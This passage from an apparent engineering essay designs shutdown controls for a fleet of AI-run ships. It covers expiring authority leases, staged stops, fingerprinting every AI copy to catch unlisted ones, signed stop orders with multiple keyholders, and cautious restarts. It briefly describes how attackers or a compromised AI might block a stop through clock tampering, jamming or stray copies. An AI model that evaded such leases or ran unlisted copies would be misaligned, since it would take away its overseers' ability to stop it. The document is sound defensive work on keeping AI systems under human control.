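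### Authority leases

Better connections will never reach every ship, so the design uses an authority lease, which cuts off the AI unless the centre keeps renewing it. A small device in each selector holds the AI's contacts closed for a limited time, here one hour, and the centre renews the lease every few minutes. To stop the AI across the fleet, the centre stops renewing the leases. If the centre can't reach a ship, that ship's lease still expires within the hour, the contacts open, and the simple controller takes the ship to a fallback state.

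The drawback is that ships also stop when nothing is wrong with the AI. If each ship loses its connection for longer than the lease once every 50 days, a fleet of 40 has 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 needless fallbacks a day, or 292 a year. If each fallback delays a ship by two hours, the fleet loses 1.6 of its 960 ship-hours a day, less than 0.2 per cent, which an owner could easily accept.

The risk is a bigger problem than the delay. If the owner needs a fleet stop once every five years and two ships are out of reach each time, the leases stop a faulty AI on an average of 0.4 ships a year. They also cause 292 needless fallbacks a year, or 730 for each useful one. The leases therefore make the fleet safer only if leaving a faulty AI in charge is more than 730 times as dangerous as a needless fallback. That may well be true in the open ocean, where a ship can slow down and wait, but it is doubtful in a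 busy strait.

The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* rates each hazard by adding a frequency score and a severity score, both on logarithmic scales. Each ship would have 7.3 needless fallbacks a year, close to the 10 a year that the procedure calls "frequent" and scores at 7. If every fallback caused minor damage, which scores 1, the total would be about 8, the same as for losing a ship once in 100 years of operation. Designers therefore have to make lease expiry almost harmless.

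A longer lease means fewer needless fallbacks but gives a faulty AI more time. In the table, doubling the lease halves the number of outages that outlast it. This is an assumption, and a real owner would use the fleet's own connection records instead.

| Lease | Needless fallbacks a day in the fleet | Longest time a ship out of reach could run a faulty AI | Distance covered in that time at 12 knots |
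| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 3.2 | 15 minutes | 3 nautical miles |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 1 hour | 12 nautical miles |
| 4 hours | 0.2 | 4 hours | 48 nautical miles |

The length of the lease can depend on where the ship is. Four hours is reasonable in mid-ocean, where there is little to hit and satellite coverage may be poor. Near land, where the ship can also use mobile networks, 15 minutes makes more sense. Before entering a narrow channel, the ship should need a lease that covers the whole passage, so that the lease can't expire halfway. This gives up some control, because if the ship loses contact in the channel, the AI will keep running it until the end of the passage.

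Leases are much easier to justify on a crewed ship, because an expired lease sets off an alarm on the bridge and an officer takes over, as in a drill.

### Stopping the ships at once or in stages

A centre's operators might not want to remove every AI at once, even if they could reach every ship. Suppose four operators are responsible for 12 ships in port or at anchor, 20 in open water, and 8 in channels or harbour approaches.

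A staged stop starts with a freeze on all 40 ships. The monitors block any request to change the route, raise the speed or move ballast, while the ships continue along their approved tracks. The AI then stops immediately on the 32 ships in port, at anchor or in open water. On each of the other eight, it keeps running until an operator has taken control or the ship has reached open water.

Whether to wait depends on how dangerous the fault is. If the eight ships wait half an hour on average, they spend four ship-hours under a faulty AI. Suppose that removing the AI from a ship that is in a channel and has no operator ready causes an accident one time in 100. Removing it from all eight would then cause 0.08 accidents on average.

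- If the fault causes one accident per 1,000 ship-hours, waiting causes 0.004 accidents. A staged stop is 20 times safer.
- If it causes one per 10 ship-hours, waiting causes 0.4. The centre should stop all the ships immediately.

The staged and immediate stops are equal at one accident per 50 ship-hours. Nobody will know the real rate during an incident, so the owner needs a default. A staged stop is the better default for a design error that shows up only in certain conditions. The centre should switch to an immediate stop if an attacker may be controlling the AI, or if several ships have had accidents within hours of one another.

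### Keeping track of versions and copies

OpenAI took ten days to find the last known copy of its research model. The owner of 40 ships can avoid such a search by giving a separate lease to every computer that can run the AI. Counting the standby on each ship, that makes 80 computers at sea. Each computer sends a digital fingerprint of its software, charts and settings when it renews its lease, because two ships with the same version number may still behave differently. If the centre receives lease requests from 81 computers, somebody has started a copy that isn't on the list.

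The list also covers copies that can't move a ship, such as one the centre uses to predict arrival times. A faulty copy at the centre could mislead the operators during a stop.

The owner also sends each update to four ships for a month before the other 36 get it, so that a new fault doesn't reach every ship at once. Staggering updates doesn't help with an error that has been in every version from the start. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is diversity of design. A different team therefore writes the example ship's simple controller, without reusing the AI's code. All 40 ships still have copies of the same controller, so it gets the most thorough testing of any software on board.

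Another company may find the fault first. ClassNK proposes a shared database of defects and near misses for autonomous ships. With the fingerprints on file, the owner could check within minutes whether a newly reported fault affects any of the 40 ships.

### Who may order a stop, and how to protect the order

An attacker might stop the fleet with a false order and demand a ransom, or block a real order to keep a compromised AI in charge. The best protection against false orders is to limit what an order can do. An order can only disconnect the AI by opening its contacts, and each ship still chooses its own fallback state, so an attacker with stolen keys could delay the fleet but couldn't steer a ship.

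Each order carries a digital signature, which shows who sent it, and a serial number, which prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded order. The signing keys are on devices that aren't connected to the centre's network, and the AI has no access to them. The lease device uses its own clock, because an attacker who could change the time might prevent a lease from ever expiring.

An attacker can stop a ship by jamming its connection for longer than the lease lasts, and signatures can't prevent this. Jamming is harder than sending one false order because the attacker has to jam each area separately, but a ship in a war zone may still need a longer lease or a crew.

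ClassNK points out that the current cybersecurity rules for ships mainly cover network attacks through satellite links and don't properly cover false signals sent to position receivers, cameras and laser sensors. The monitor should therefore compare the satellite position with the radar picture and the charted depth. If they disagree, it should slow the ship down and not rely on any one of them alone.

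Any master can remove the AI from their own ship, and any operator can do so for a ship in their care. One person on duty can order the fleet-wide freeze, since a mistaken freeze does little harm. A full fleet stop needs two people from a list of six. If each can be reached within five minutes 70 per cent of the time, at least two of the six will be available 99 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent if the stop needed two specific people.

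The six keyholders include engineers and ships' officers, who don't need senior management's approval to act. At Cruise, engineering and safety staff asked about grounding the cars, but executives decided against it. Another keyholder works for the AI's developer, which may learn of a fault before the owner does. A flag state can order the company to stop the fleet but doesn't hold a key, because a ship may change its flag and an attacker would have one more key to steal.

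### Restart

Restarting the fleet should be harder than stopping it. The AI stays off on each ship until the following have happened:

1. Engineers have found the cause and reproduced the fault in a simulator.
2. The corrected software has passed the test that the old version failed, and all the earlier tests.
3. The fingerprint of every computer on the ship, including the standby, matches the corrected version.
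4. The crew or the centre has cancelled every request and scheduled action left by the old version.
5. The flag state has received notice, and the master has accepted the AI back.

If engineers can't reproduce the fault, they can't show that they have fixed it, and a few days at sea without it won't prove much. Suppose the fault appeared twice in 200 ship-days, or about once in 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the new rate is lower than that, the owner would need about 300 ship-days without a fault. That would take one ship ten months. Using ten ships would cut the time to a month but expose more people to the risk. Replaying the fleet's recorded voyages through the new software is faster, but it can't show how other ships would have reacted if the software had manoeuvred differently.

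The owner therefore restarts in stages too. One ship goes first, in open water with a crew on board, followed by four and then ten. Until the 300 ship-days are complete, the remaining 25 sail under manual control with temporary crews or stay in port. That could cost far more than all the needless fallbacks in a year, and the owner will be under pressure to shorten the wait. The owner should write the number of ship-days into the company's safety procedures before the first ship sails, when nobody is yet losing money by keeping to it.
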